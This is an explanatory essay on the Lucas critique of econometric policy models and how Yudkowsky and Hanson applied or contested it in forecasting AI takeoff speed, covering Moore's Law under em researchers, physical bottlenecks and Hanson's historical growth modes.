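# The Lucas critique and trend extrapolation in debates about AI takeoff

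## What Lucas argued about economic forecasts and policy

The Lucas critique is an argument from macroeconomics about when a pattern in past data can guide a forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas directed it at the statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. He argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under one policy need not hold under another. Writers on artificial intelligence later took up the argument. Some forecasters extend measured growth curves, such as those for computing power or the world economy, past the arrival of AI that can do research. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used Lucas's argument against such forecasts. He argued that the curves come from a period in which humans did the research and need not continue once machines do it.

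Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the dispute is over how fast and how concentrated it would be. An intelligence explosion would happen if AI improved AI and each improvement sped up the next. Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a measured curve forward. Forecasters often combine it with an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, without modelling the details of the present one. The economist Robin Hanson has forecast a future jump in economic growth this way. How far Lucas's argument damages such forecasts depends on exactly what he argued, which was narrower than many later uses of it.

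### The model and its fixed coefficients

An econometric model is a set of equations whose coefficients an economist estimates from past data. Lucas wrote the standard kind as a single line:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, including output, prices and employment. x is the set of outside influences on the economy, including those a government sets, such as tax rates. ε is the random shocks, F is the form of the equations, and θ is the list of coefficients. To compare two policies, the economist estimates θ once, then runs the equations forward using the future path of x under each policy.

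Lucas objected to using the same θ in both runs. The equations in F describe how households spend and how firms invest and set prices, and these decisions all depend on expectations about the future. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine, for example, has to guess next year's taxes. The estimated coefficients therefore partly reflect expectations people formed under the old policy. Holding θ fixed while changing the policy assumes that people's beliefs about policy will stay the same.

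Household spending is the simplest example. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a steady fraction of their expected long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes. An equation relating spending to current and past income will therefore fit the data well. Suppose the government then announces a permanent tax cut. Households know that their long-run income has risen by the full amount, so they raise their spending at once. The equation instead predicts a slow climb, because it was fitted to past rises in income that usually proved partly temporary. Taylor (2013) works through this example in the lecture slides *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*.

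With a constant tax cut, the error fades over the years because the fitted equation slowly catches up. But Lucas showed that if the supplement to income grows exponentially, the forecast stays wrong by a fixed proportion forever. As an illustration, suppose the supplement grows at 2% a year, households discount the future by 5% a year, and the weights on past income shrink by a factor of 0.6 with each year further back. The fitted equation then captures only about 60% of the true effect on spending, however long the economist waits.

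Lucas proposed a different structure:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first line is a policy rule that describes how the government sets x in response to the state of the economy, where λ represents the settings of the rule and η represents random departures from it. The second line is the old model, except that the coefficients θ now depend on the rule. A change of policy is a change in λ, which alters both the path of x and θ. The economist therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a single list of numbers. That requires structural parameters, which stay the same under the change in question, and Lucas looked for them in tastes and technology. It also requires microfoundations, which explain the aggregate pattern through the behaviour and constraints that produce it.

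### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the inverse relationship between inflation and unemployment in past data. By the 1960s many economists read it as a menu of policy options, from which a government could choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps disagreed and held that a permanent rise in inflation would not change average unemployment. Economists tested this claim by running simulations on the large econometric models, and almost all the simulations contradicted it. Lucas thought these tests were irrelevant to the claim and built a small model to show why. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, still uses the menu interpretation as the classic example of the fallacy.

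In Lucas's model, sellers work in many separate markets. Each one sees the price of the good in that market but cannot directly see the general price level. If the local price has risen relative to prices elsewhere, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen together, it does not. The seller has to guess how much of the rise is local, and does so from experience. Averaged over all markets, the result is:

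output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Lucas reuses the letter θ here for a single number, the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers attribute to their own market. β is how strongly they respond to a rise they believe is local. τ² is the variance of relative prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Output is in logarithms, so small gaps can be read as percentages. Lucas saw no reason for β or τ² to change with policy on aggregate demand, but expected inflation and σ² do change with it.

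Suppose, for illustration, that θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. If inflation turns out to be 4%, the surprise is two points and output rises 1% above normal. An economist with data from years when people expected 2% will find a stable slope of 0.5, and adding earlier inflation rates to the equation will not improve the fit. The data seem to show that two more points of inflation raise output by 1%. But if the government now holds inflation at 4% and people come to expect it, there is no surprise and output returns to normal. The slope is still 0.5, but the constant term in the economist's equation has changed because it depends on expected inflation, which has risen from 2% to 4%.

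Policy can change the slope as well. When σ² equals τ², θ is 0.5, and sellers treat half of any surprise as local. If erratic policy makes the general price level more volatile, so that σ² is four times τ², sellers learn to treat only a fifth of any surprise as local, and θ drops to 0.2. With β equal to 1, the same two-point surprise now raises output by 0.4% instead of 1%, so the curve is flatter on a graph with output on the vertical axis.

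Policy can also have a stronger effect than the old models suggest, as Lucas's other example shows. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the cost of new equipment, would raise investment. Their method implicitly assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent. But governments that use a credit to fight recessions want it to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated how much firms' beliefs about the credit's duration would change its effect, using a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation. A credit that comes often and always lapses after a year had about seven times the effect of a permanent one. In a more realistic case, where the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. The calculation lets firms reach their desired stock of equipment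 within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to shrink the ratio somewhat.

### What Lucas left standing

Lucas thought his conclusion had "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. In practice, forecasters did not rely on fixed parameters θ. They re-estimated their equations often, ignored data from before 1947, and shifted the constant term when recent errors all ran in one direction. Lucas modelled this practice by letting θ follow a random walk, drifting a little each period in no particular direction. The drift is small over a few quarters, so forecasts are good, but the uncertainty grows without limit over the long run. A good short-term record is therefore no evidence that the same model can compare policies over decades. Even short-term forecasts can sometimes fail. For example, an openly temporary tax surcharge immediately changes the link between income and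 spending.

Lucas argued that if a government adopts a rule and people understand it, an economist still has some hope of estimating θ(λ) and predicting how they will respond. Responses to improvised or unprecedented measures are harder to predict. For example, the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962 was new, so nobody could say with confidence what firms believed about its future. Taylor recalls that the critique left monetary economists with the impression of a "mission impossible", but regards it as constructive because it came with an alternative method.

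A third limit, stated in a footnote, matters more for technology forecasts than anything in the main text. Lucas attributes part of the drift in θ to people adapting their decisions, but adds that some of it has another source. His exception is technological change, which shifts the relationship between inputs and output, and which he thought a random walk probably describes well. The critique as Lucas stated it therefore does not cover changes in a technology trend that have technological causes. Such a trend is still hard to extrapolate far ahead, because a random walk makes distant forecasts very uncertain.

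### Narrow and broad readings

The term "Lucas critique" now covers two arguments. Lucas himself made the narrow one, that when policy changes, people revise their expectations and decisions, so the old coefficients no longer hold. The broad argument is that a regularity can fail whenever the causes that produced it change, even if expectations play no part. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had already raised this broader idea in 1938. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, a history of the replies to Lucas written by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, also traces the concern with structural change to Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) and to work by Jan Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak in the 1950s. Lucas acknowledged that Marschak and Tinbergen had anticipated him.

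The two readings explain the 1970s differently. Inflation and unemployment rose together after the oil shock of October 1973, and the Phillips curve seemed to vanish. Lucas's argument suggested that inflationary policy had changed what people expected. Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein, who built large econometric models, blamed oil and food prices. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that Eckstein simulated seven shocks to the American economy, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and that only the energy crisis reproduced both the high inflation and the high unemployment. If Eckstein was right, the curve failed because a cause outside the equation had changed, and a change in expectations isn't needed to explain the failure.

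Yudkowsky's point about AI depends only on the broad argument, so it is easier to defend but less informative. In the Phillips curve example, the narrow argument implies that the constant term falls by one percentage point of output, whereas the broad argument doesn't give the direction or size of the change until somebody models the causes.

### How the critique fared in data

Lucas and his ally Thomas Sargent conceded in 1979 that whether a given model is structural is an empirical question. Economists have tested models mostly by checking whether their coefficients changed after a known shift in policy.

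The clearest evidence for Lucas's argument comes from the study covering the longest period. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith estimated how wages respond to prices and unemployment, using annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found large, statistically significant shifts in 1914, when countries abandoned the classical gold standard, and in the late 1960s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates was breaking up. Their follow-up, *The Phillips Curve, the Persistence of Inflation, and the Lucas Critique* (1991), points to the mechanism. Inflation was more persistent under managed exchange rates than under gold, so a year of rising prices became a better guide to the next year, and the estimated Phillips curves reflect the difference, as Lucas's argument predicts.

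Tests on a single, sharper policy change gave Lucas less support. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, tightened monetary policy and publicly switched to targeting the money supply. Olivier Blanchard took two equations from large models already in use and re-estimated them, adding the years after 1978 one at a time. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the coefficients of the Phillips curve hardly moved, at least until 1982, but the equation linking short-term to long-term interest rates did shift. Bennett McCallum objected that Lucas's argument assumes people believe the new policy. If they doubted that the Federal Reserve would persist, their expectations would have adjusted slowly. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it means forecasters also need to know how soon people will be convinced.

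Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, then compared small models of the US economy on data from 1966 to 1997. One model used only past values of inflation and output, the approach Lucas had warned about. The others included expectations of the future, as his followers recommended. The backward-looking model showed no significant instability across the known policy breaks of 1979, 1982 and 1987, while the forward-looking ones did. However, when Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, the test rejected stability for the backward-looking model too, with a p-value of about 0.02. They concluded that the effect Lucas described exists in principle but does not seem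 very large.

Such tests can miss the effect even when it is present. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important. The standard test, which checks whether an equation stays the same when the process behind its inputs changes, could not detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated 120 periods of a two-variable economy and reversed the sign of nearly every coefficient halfway through, while keeping the averages constant. The test detected the change less than a quarter of the time, although the effects of policy had changed drastically.

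Shifts in averages are much easier to detect, and Hendry argues that they cause most real forecast failures. He takes this as evidence against Lucas, but that seems hasty, because in Lucas's inflation example the constant term goes wrong first, which makes forecasts persistently miss the average.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified another reason for the missing evidence. The economy became calmer around 1980, when the Federal Reserve also took a tougher line on inflation, so the random errors in the equations shrank as the coefficients moved. Common tests assume that the size of the errors stays constant, and they lose much of their power when it does not. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in error size, they found the break in American data that earlier studies had missed.

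These results weaken the claim that the critique is empirically empty, though they do not show that ignoring it always leads to serious errors. Castelnuovo (2006), in *Regime Shifts and the Stability of Backward Looking Phillips Curves*, simulated Sweden's move to a floating exchange rate in 1992 and found an effect that was statistically relevant but of no overwhelming economic importance. A relationship that should shift in principle may shift only slightly, or late, in practice. Forecasters can use Lucas's argument to identify where a shift might occur, but to estimate its size and timing they need a model of the particular change or data gathered after it. In the Volcker case, three years of data were not enough to show the shift in the Phillips curve.

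## Moore's Law when computers do the research

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. People also use the name loosely for growth in computing speed, and often give the doubling time as 18 months. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore says he predicted that the doubling time would go from one year to two, and that he never said 18 months. The calculations below use 18 months because Yudkowsky does.

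In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts a 2001 conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart that extended a single Moore's Law trend through the points at which a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to continue a trend set by human researchers past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep Moore's Law going. The trend would stay on course only if chips became harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. He adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his position since.

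Yudkowsky thought the 18-month doubling time reflects how fast human engineers think and work. Each generation of chips takes a certain amount of invention and testing, so faster engineers should produce a steeper curve.

This argument is older than its connection with Lucas. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, with a short version by Yudkowsky in 1996. It came up again in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In one of the first, "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky objected to extending Moore's Law across a change in its "causal generator", which was human engineers thinking at a fixed speed. He did not object to extending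 the curve from 2008 to 2015, since he expected no such change by then. Neither that post nor his other main post on Moore's Law from the debate mentions Lucas. The 2013 paper, which the book reprints as its last chapter, names the Lucas critique and sets it against the outside view.

### The naive calculation

The other post, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), works out what would happen if the researchers were ems, software emulations of scanned human brains, running on the chips they design. Let s be computer speed, with a starting value of 1, and let x be the time the researchers experience, in months. Suppose that speed doubles with every 18 months of research:

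s = 2^(x/18)

For human researchers, x is the same as calendar time t, and the equation is ordinary Moore's Law. Past data therefore cannot show whether chips improve with calendar time or with research time, because the two have always advanced together. Yudkowsky prefers research time on causal grounds. For ems the two come apart, because an em on a chip twice as fast experiences two months of research in every calendar month:

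dx/dt = s

Combining the two equations gives

ds/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × s²

s = 1 / (1 − t × ln 2 / 18)

The growth rate now rises with computer speed. The first doubling takes 13 months, the second takes 6.5, and speed becomes infinite after about 26 months (18/ln 2).

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also gives a stepwise version in which the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. The stepwise total is longer because the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster chips, whereas in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

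No real computer can be infinitely fast, so the assumptions have to fail somewhere. Yudkowsky presents the calculation as a naive extrapolation whose numbers are no more believable than Kurzweil's straight line. He defends only the claim that research should go substantially faster if researchers can turn its results into faster thinking. In a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) had already called the scenario an illustration. He also called it a "least-case argument", because it leaves out any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson (1998) replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to deal with those before using it as a lower bound.

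The equation for s may be too optimistic. Hanson (1996), on the Extropians mailing list, had asked for an argument that computer power doubles every two years of the researchers' own time, the figure Yudkowsky used then. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried weaker assumptions because he thought exponential returns to knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. Speed still reaches infinity in finite time if it grows with the exponential of the square root of accumulated knowledge, or with the square of knowledge. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. Any power of knowledge above 1 is enough for speed to reach infinity, although a power close to 1 takes much longer.

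The calculation also treats past research effort as constant, but that effort changed over time. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, objected that the pace of hardware improvement had not risen in proportion to the number of hardware researchers. He also doubted that assigning many people to computer research in 1700 would have achieved much.

If the research workforce was growing, chip speed rose as a power of accumulated research effort instead of exponentially with it. Suppose effort doubled every five years while chip speed doubled every 18 months. Speed then grew as accumulated effort to the power 60/18, or about 3.3. If the number of researchers stayed fixed once ems took over, speed would become infinite after about 37 months instead of 26. The power would be below 1 only if effort had doubled faster than speed, and Yudkowsky states that Intel's research and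 factory spending doubled more slowly than the computing power of its chips. Modern estimates of the returns to research are meant to measure this same power.

Yudkowsky also thinks extra speed is worth more than extra people. Much research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year cannot replace ten people working for ten years. If so, the progress made as the workforce grew understates what faster researchers could do. But nobody has observed a research team thinking at ten times human speed, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

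### Work that does not speed up

Thinking is only part of making chips. Engineers also build factories, grow crystals, run wafers through hundreds of steps and test the chips. The 2008 version assumes that robots, sensors and factories all speed up along with the researchers.

Suppose instead that 5.4 of the original 18 months are physical work that nobody can speed up, and that only the other 12.6 months shrink as chips improve. The table compares this case with the stepwise calculation. The 5.4-month figure is illustrative and does not come from industry data.

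| Doubling of computer speed | Human researchers (months) | Ems, all work speeds up (months) | Ems, 5.4 months stay fixed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 11.7 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 18 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Total for ten doublings | 180 | 36 | 79 |

With the bottleneck, growth is still much faster than with human researchers, but speed never becomes infinite. The doubling time falls towards 5.4 months, so the curve approaches another exponential that grows about 3.3 times as fast as the old one. If physical work took 90% of the original time, growth would end up only 11% faster. Yudkowsky's claim that growth would speed up holds if any part of the work speeds up, but his stronger claim, that it would be far faster, depends on how large that part is.

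Yudkowsky supports the stronger claim with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks a mind could physically run a million times as fast as a human one. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and in less than a day it would do as many years of thinking as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He asks whether anyone would still expect such a mind to need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

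That makes an unchanged 18 months very hard to believe, but the physical work is still a bottleneck. In the illustration, a million-fold speed-up cuts the 12.6 months of thinking to about 33 seconds, but the doubling still takes 5.4 months. Researchers that fast would look for ways to shorten the physical work, by simulating more experiments or designing quicker equipment. *Sustained Strong Recursion* allows for this by saying that if sensors and manipulators are the limit, the forecaster should apply the same calculation to their rate of improvement. The result then depends on a curve much less well measured than Moore's Law.

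### Feedback already in the curve

Moore's Law has always described engineers who work with computers. Damien Sullivan (1998), answering Hanson's message, wrote that he would build one chip, use it to design a faster one, and use that to design a faster one still. He doubted that engineers could build current chips without the earlier ones, at least within two years. On this view, Moore's Law already included the feedback that Yudkowsky wanted to add, and Sullivan expected that feedback to keep producing exponential growth without an explosion.

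Russell Wallace revived the objection in 2008, arguing in a comment on "The Weak Inside View" that every generation of chips needs more machine help than the last just to keep the doubling time steady. In a comment on "Sustained Strong Recursion" the same year, Tim Tyler extended the point beyond Intel, arguing that its chips also help the people who write software tools and design other computer parts, and that Intel's engineers then use the results.

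In Moravec's equations, two different histories produce the same exponential curve. In the first, humans do the research at a steady pace and computer speed rises exponentially with accumulated knowledge. In the second, computers do the research and speed rises only in proportion to knowledge. If ems take over the research, speed goes to infinity in the first history. In the second, nothing changes, because computers were already doing the research, and Kurzweil's straight line is correct. The real history is some mixture of the two, and the proportions cannot be determined from a chart of chip speeds.

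Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test whether computers were driving chip research. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not copy them. If computers were driving the research, progress would be far slower in the first case and far faster in the second. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would only change from 18 months to perhaps 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. Ems given chips six doublings ahead, by contrast, would do research 64 times as fast in calendar time. He concluded that engineers who run on computers are in a very different position from engineers who only use them. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did.

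Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, replied that the guess about the company was wrong and that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths. Engineers find and fix these with physically realistic simulations, whose quality usually depends on the computing power available. Intel also couldn't easily make up for slow processors by using more of them, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change.

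When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Harris estimated that the speed of chip design would scale closely with computing power, so that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. With computers from ten years in the past, new designs would appear much more slowly and involve fewer risks. He was less sure about process development, the work of making transistors smaller, which requires many physical experiments. He conservatively assumed that computing power would make no difference to it. Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation.

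Harris's answer counts against Yudkowsky's guess in the case of chip design, but not in the case of transistor density, the quantity Moore originally tracked, because density depends on process development. This helps Yudkowsky less than it seems, because if slow experiments keep better computers from speeding up process development much, they will limit faster researchers too. An em (a brain emulation) has to wait for the same wafers.

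Design has a similar limit. Harris observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the added complexity used up the added computing power. A simulation takes as long on a given chip whether a human or an em is waiting for the result. Ems would save the time that human engineers spend thinking between simulations, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much time that was. A speed-up is still more likely than not, because human thinking was one part of the process that had not become faster, but it would probably be much smaller than the naive calculation gives.

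### How closely the argument follows Lucas

Yudkowsky's argument has the same structure as Lucas's. Both men start from a relationship that fits past data, identify a cause behind it that is about to change, and look for something deeper that will stay the same. The table pairs the corresponding parts of the two arguments.

| Part of the argument | Lucas | Yudkowsky on Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|
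| Pattern in past data | Inflation and unemployment | Computer speed and calendar time |
| What changes (Lucas's policy rule, λ) | How the government sets policy | Who does the research, and how fast they think |
| Coefficient that shifts (θ) | Constant term and slope of the Phillips curve | The 18-month doubling time |
| What should stay fixed | Tastes and technology | How much research each improvement takes |
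| Who adapts | Households and firms, by revising their expectations | Nobody has to |

Yudkowsky's argument differs from Lucas's in the last row. In Yudkowsky's argument, faster researchers replace slower ones, and the doubling time would change even if everyone's expectations stayed the same, so the argument needs only the broad reading of the critique. Lucas's evidence about expectations doesn't directly support it, and Lucas had set technological change apart from his own argument.

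Lucas and Yudkowsky also treat different kinds of things as fixed. Lucas could take technology as given while he studied a change in policy. Yudkowsky is trying to predict the course of technology, so he has to treat something more basic as fixed, the difficulty of improving chips, which he concedes is hard to observe directly. Hanson objects to quantities like this one as untested abstractions.

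In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected from Moore's Law. If so, the real difficulty of improving chips could have varied irregularly while the published curve stayed smooth. Moore gave this idea some support when he told Scientific American that the law had in one respect become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort to do it.

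If Intel set its research spending to keep to the 18-month doubling time, that figure is partly a target, and Lucas's narrow argument applies after all. Cheap, fast AI researchers might at first lead chip companies to spend less on research and keep to the usual schedule, which would preserve Kurzweil's trend line for a while. Once one company found it profitable to move faster, its rivals would expect a quicker pace and spend to match it, and the doubling time would fall. The timing would then depend on competition between chip makers as well as on how fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky thought the idea about Intel's spending was testable, since somebody at the company must have made those decisions, but he did not know how to test it with easily available data.

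## Hanson's forecast from past changes in economic growth

Hanson bases his forecast on past changes in the world economy's growth rate and treats the next change as another of the same kind, whereas Kurzweil extended a single curve through a change in who does the research. Hanson expects machine intelligence to cause the next change, probably in the form of ems (emulations of human brains).

### Growth modes and the jumps between them

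A growth mode, in Hanson's terms, is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a series of these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so Hanson bases the early figures on population estimates, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. His preferred version of the model has three economic modes. He adds an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, because a human economy could not begin until human-sized brains had evolved. The speed-ups in the table are calculated from the doubling times.

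| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson attributes the jumps to very rare cases in which a fast-growing part of the economy changes it so deeply that everything else speeds up to match. In his account, many parts of an economy grow faster than the whole, but almost all slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A new growth mode may only be possible above a certain scale or level of technology, which would explain why the jumps come after similar amounts of growth.

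To forecast the next jump, Hanson assumes that the size of the speed-up and the amount of growth between jumps each come from a fixed distribution, and he treats the past speed-ups as samples. Dividing industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years, because in the model the slow transition to industry was still under way. Dividing 15 years by the same speed-ups gives three to five weeks. In a 2008 blog post, Hanson put the new doubling time at a week to a month, which covers most of both results.

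The forecast is much less precise about timing. The next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and should come in 2072 if it lasts for as many as brain growth did. In the 2008 post, Hanson called the next transition perhaps overdue and expected it to take a few years at most.

The forecast is based on very few cases. Only two of the 54 data points in the series fall before 10,000 B.C. One of the three speed-ups comes from comparing brain size with economic output, so output itself has sped up only twice. Even that count depends on the formula. A sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. The next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's June 1998 message *Long-Run Growth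 Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson mentions a doubling time of days but writes that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

Hanson also tried both versions on data up to 1900. The four-exponential version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

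The preferred version, fitted to the full data, seems to have erred in the other direction. It implied that in 2020 farming and industry would contribute equally and output would double about every 12.5 years. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the actual doubling time as around 25 years. Some of the gap may come from different ways of measuring output. But the speed-ups look so similar only because the model uses a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, which the world economy has not reached. If that is changed to 15 years, industry grew about 61 times as fast as farming, and the forecast doubling time widens to between three weeks and three months, which would still be far faster than any growth on record.

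### What the outside view has evidence for

Hanson presented the 2008 forecast as an outside view, and warned that people usually find some reason to treat the present case as an exception. The term "outside view" comes from experimental psychology, and Yudkowsky cites a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo as its source. The experiments Yudkowsky describes are about everyday planning.

Yudkowsky (2010) gives the figures in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Experimenters asked one group of people to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked about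 similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, which would have been the right forecast.

Forecasters in such cases have many past results, and the new case resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. There are only two or three past cases of growth modes, and the rise of farming has little in common with the spread of early humans. The experiments therefore give Hanson's forecast little direct support, although a forecaster with so few cases may have no better method.

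Yudkowsky complained that people used the label to stop others from making further arguments. Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with those arguments at length and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end the discussion this way, but held that Hanson had done so in the 2008 post.

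### Where the Lucas critique applies

Hanson expects the coefficients of growth to change in a new growth mode, so he avoids the practice Lucas criticized, which is carrying coefficients over from one regime to the next. In Lucas's notation, a new growth mode is a change in the regime λ that brings new coefficients θ. Hanson estimates the size of the change in θ from earlier changes, and assumes only that the next jump comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. To apply Lucas's critique to this forecast, a critic has to argue that the next jump will have causes that were absent from the earlier jumps.

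Yudkowsky thinks the new cause is that minds will be able to improve themselves. Human brains of essentially one design produced all the technology in recorded history. People could reinvest the gains in more people, better tools and more knowledge, but they could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's algorithms. An AI could make all of these changes to itself. Yudkowsky expects better-designed minds to be the most valuable, followed by larger or faster minds, and then additional minds.

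Yudkowsky's evidence comes from animals and from chess. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. Yudkowsky admits to "considerable handwaving" when he uses such comparisons to make claims about how research would scale.

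However, one of Hanson's jumps did involve better minds. The 152-fold speed-up in growth from animal brains to human hunters is about the same size as the jump to industry, which suggests that better minds need not produce an unusually large jump. This test is weak because it compares growth in brain size with growth in population. Yudkowsky could also reply that early humans, like other animals, could not redesign their own brains.

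Yudkowsky also criticised another 1998 paper, in which Hanson modelled an economy of ems, where anyone who buys a computer can run another skilled worker on it. Output in the model doubles within months. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had added only more minds and left out faster, larger and better-designed ones. After reading a draft of the 2013 paper, Hanson replied that modellers can hardly avoid leaving out important factors, and that leaving one out does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that the factors omitted here would all raise growth, so leaving them out predictably biases the estimate downward.

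Hanson had already given a partial answer in 2008, in an exchange that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He explained that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that the owner of chips a hundred times faster could run more researchers or faster ones, and would choose whichever mix achieved most, so the gain must be at least as large as if the same researchers worked a hundred times as fast. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

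Yudkowsky is probably right about the direction of the bias in the em model, if nothing else is missing from it. Leaving out slow physical experiments, which limited the speed-up in the Moore's Law case, would bias the model in the opposite direction. His argument also does not apply to the forecast from past jumps in growth, because the sizes of those jumps already include the effects of whatever caused them. That forecast is also faster than the em model's, with the economy doubling in weeks instead of months. To show that it is too low, Yudkowsky would have to argue separately that self-improvement has no counterpart in the historical record.

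### Testing new ideas on familiar cases

Hanson makes his main counter-argument in a 2008 post, "Test Near, Apply Far". He argues that new theories and concepts are easy to invent, and that many can be made to fit a distant, poorly understood event. People should therefore test them first on familiar cases, where data are plentiful and rival theories exist for comparison. If a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe, Hanson would want to know where on Earth somebody could find or make some. For distant cases, he would rely on concepts that have already worked in familiar ones.

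Hanson thought that growth economics met this standard, since hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking its concepts against data and against each other. Yudkowsky's concepts of "optimization power" and "recursion" had not been tested this way. Lucas's own practice supports Hanson. Lucas began his examples with household spending because the theory behind it had a sound rationale and unusual empirical success, and he could use that theory to say how far the old equations would go wrong. Without a tested theory of intelligence, a critic of growth forecasts has a reason to distrust the old pattern but no reliable replacement for it.

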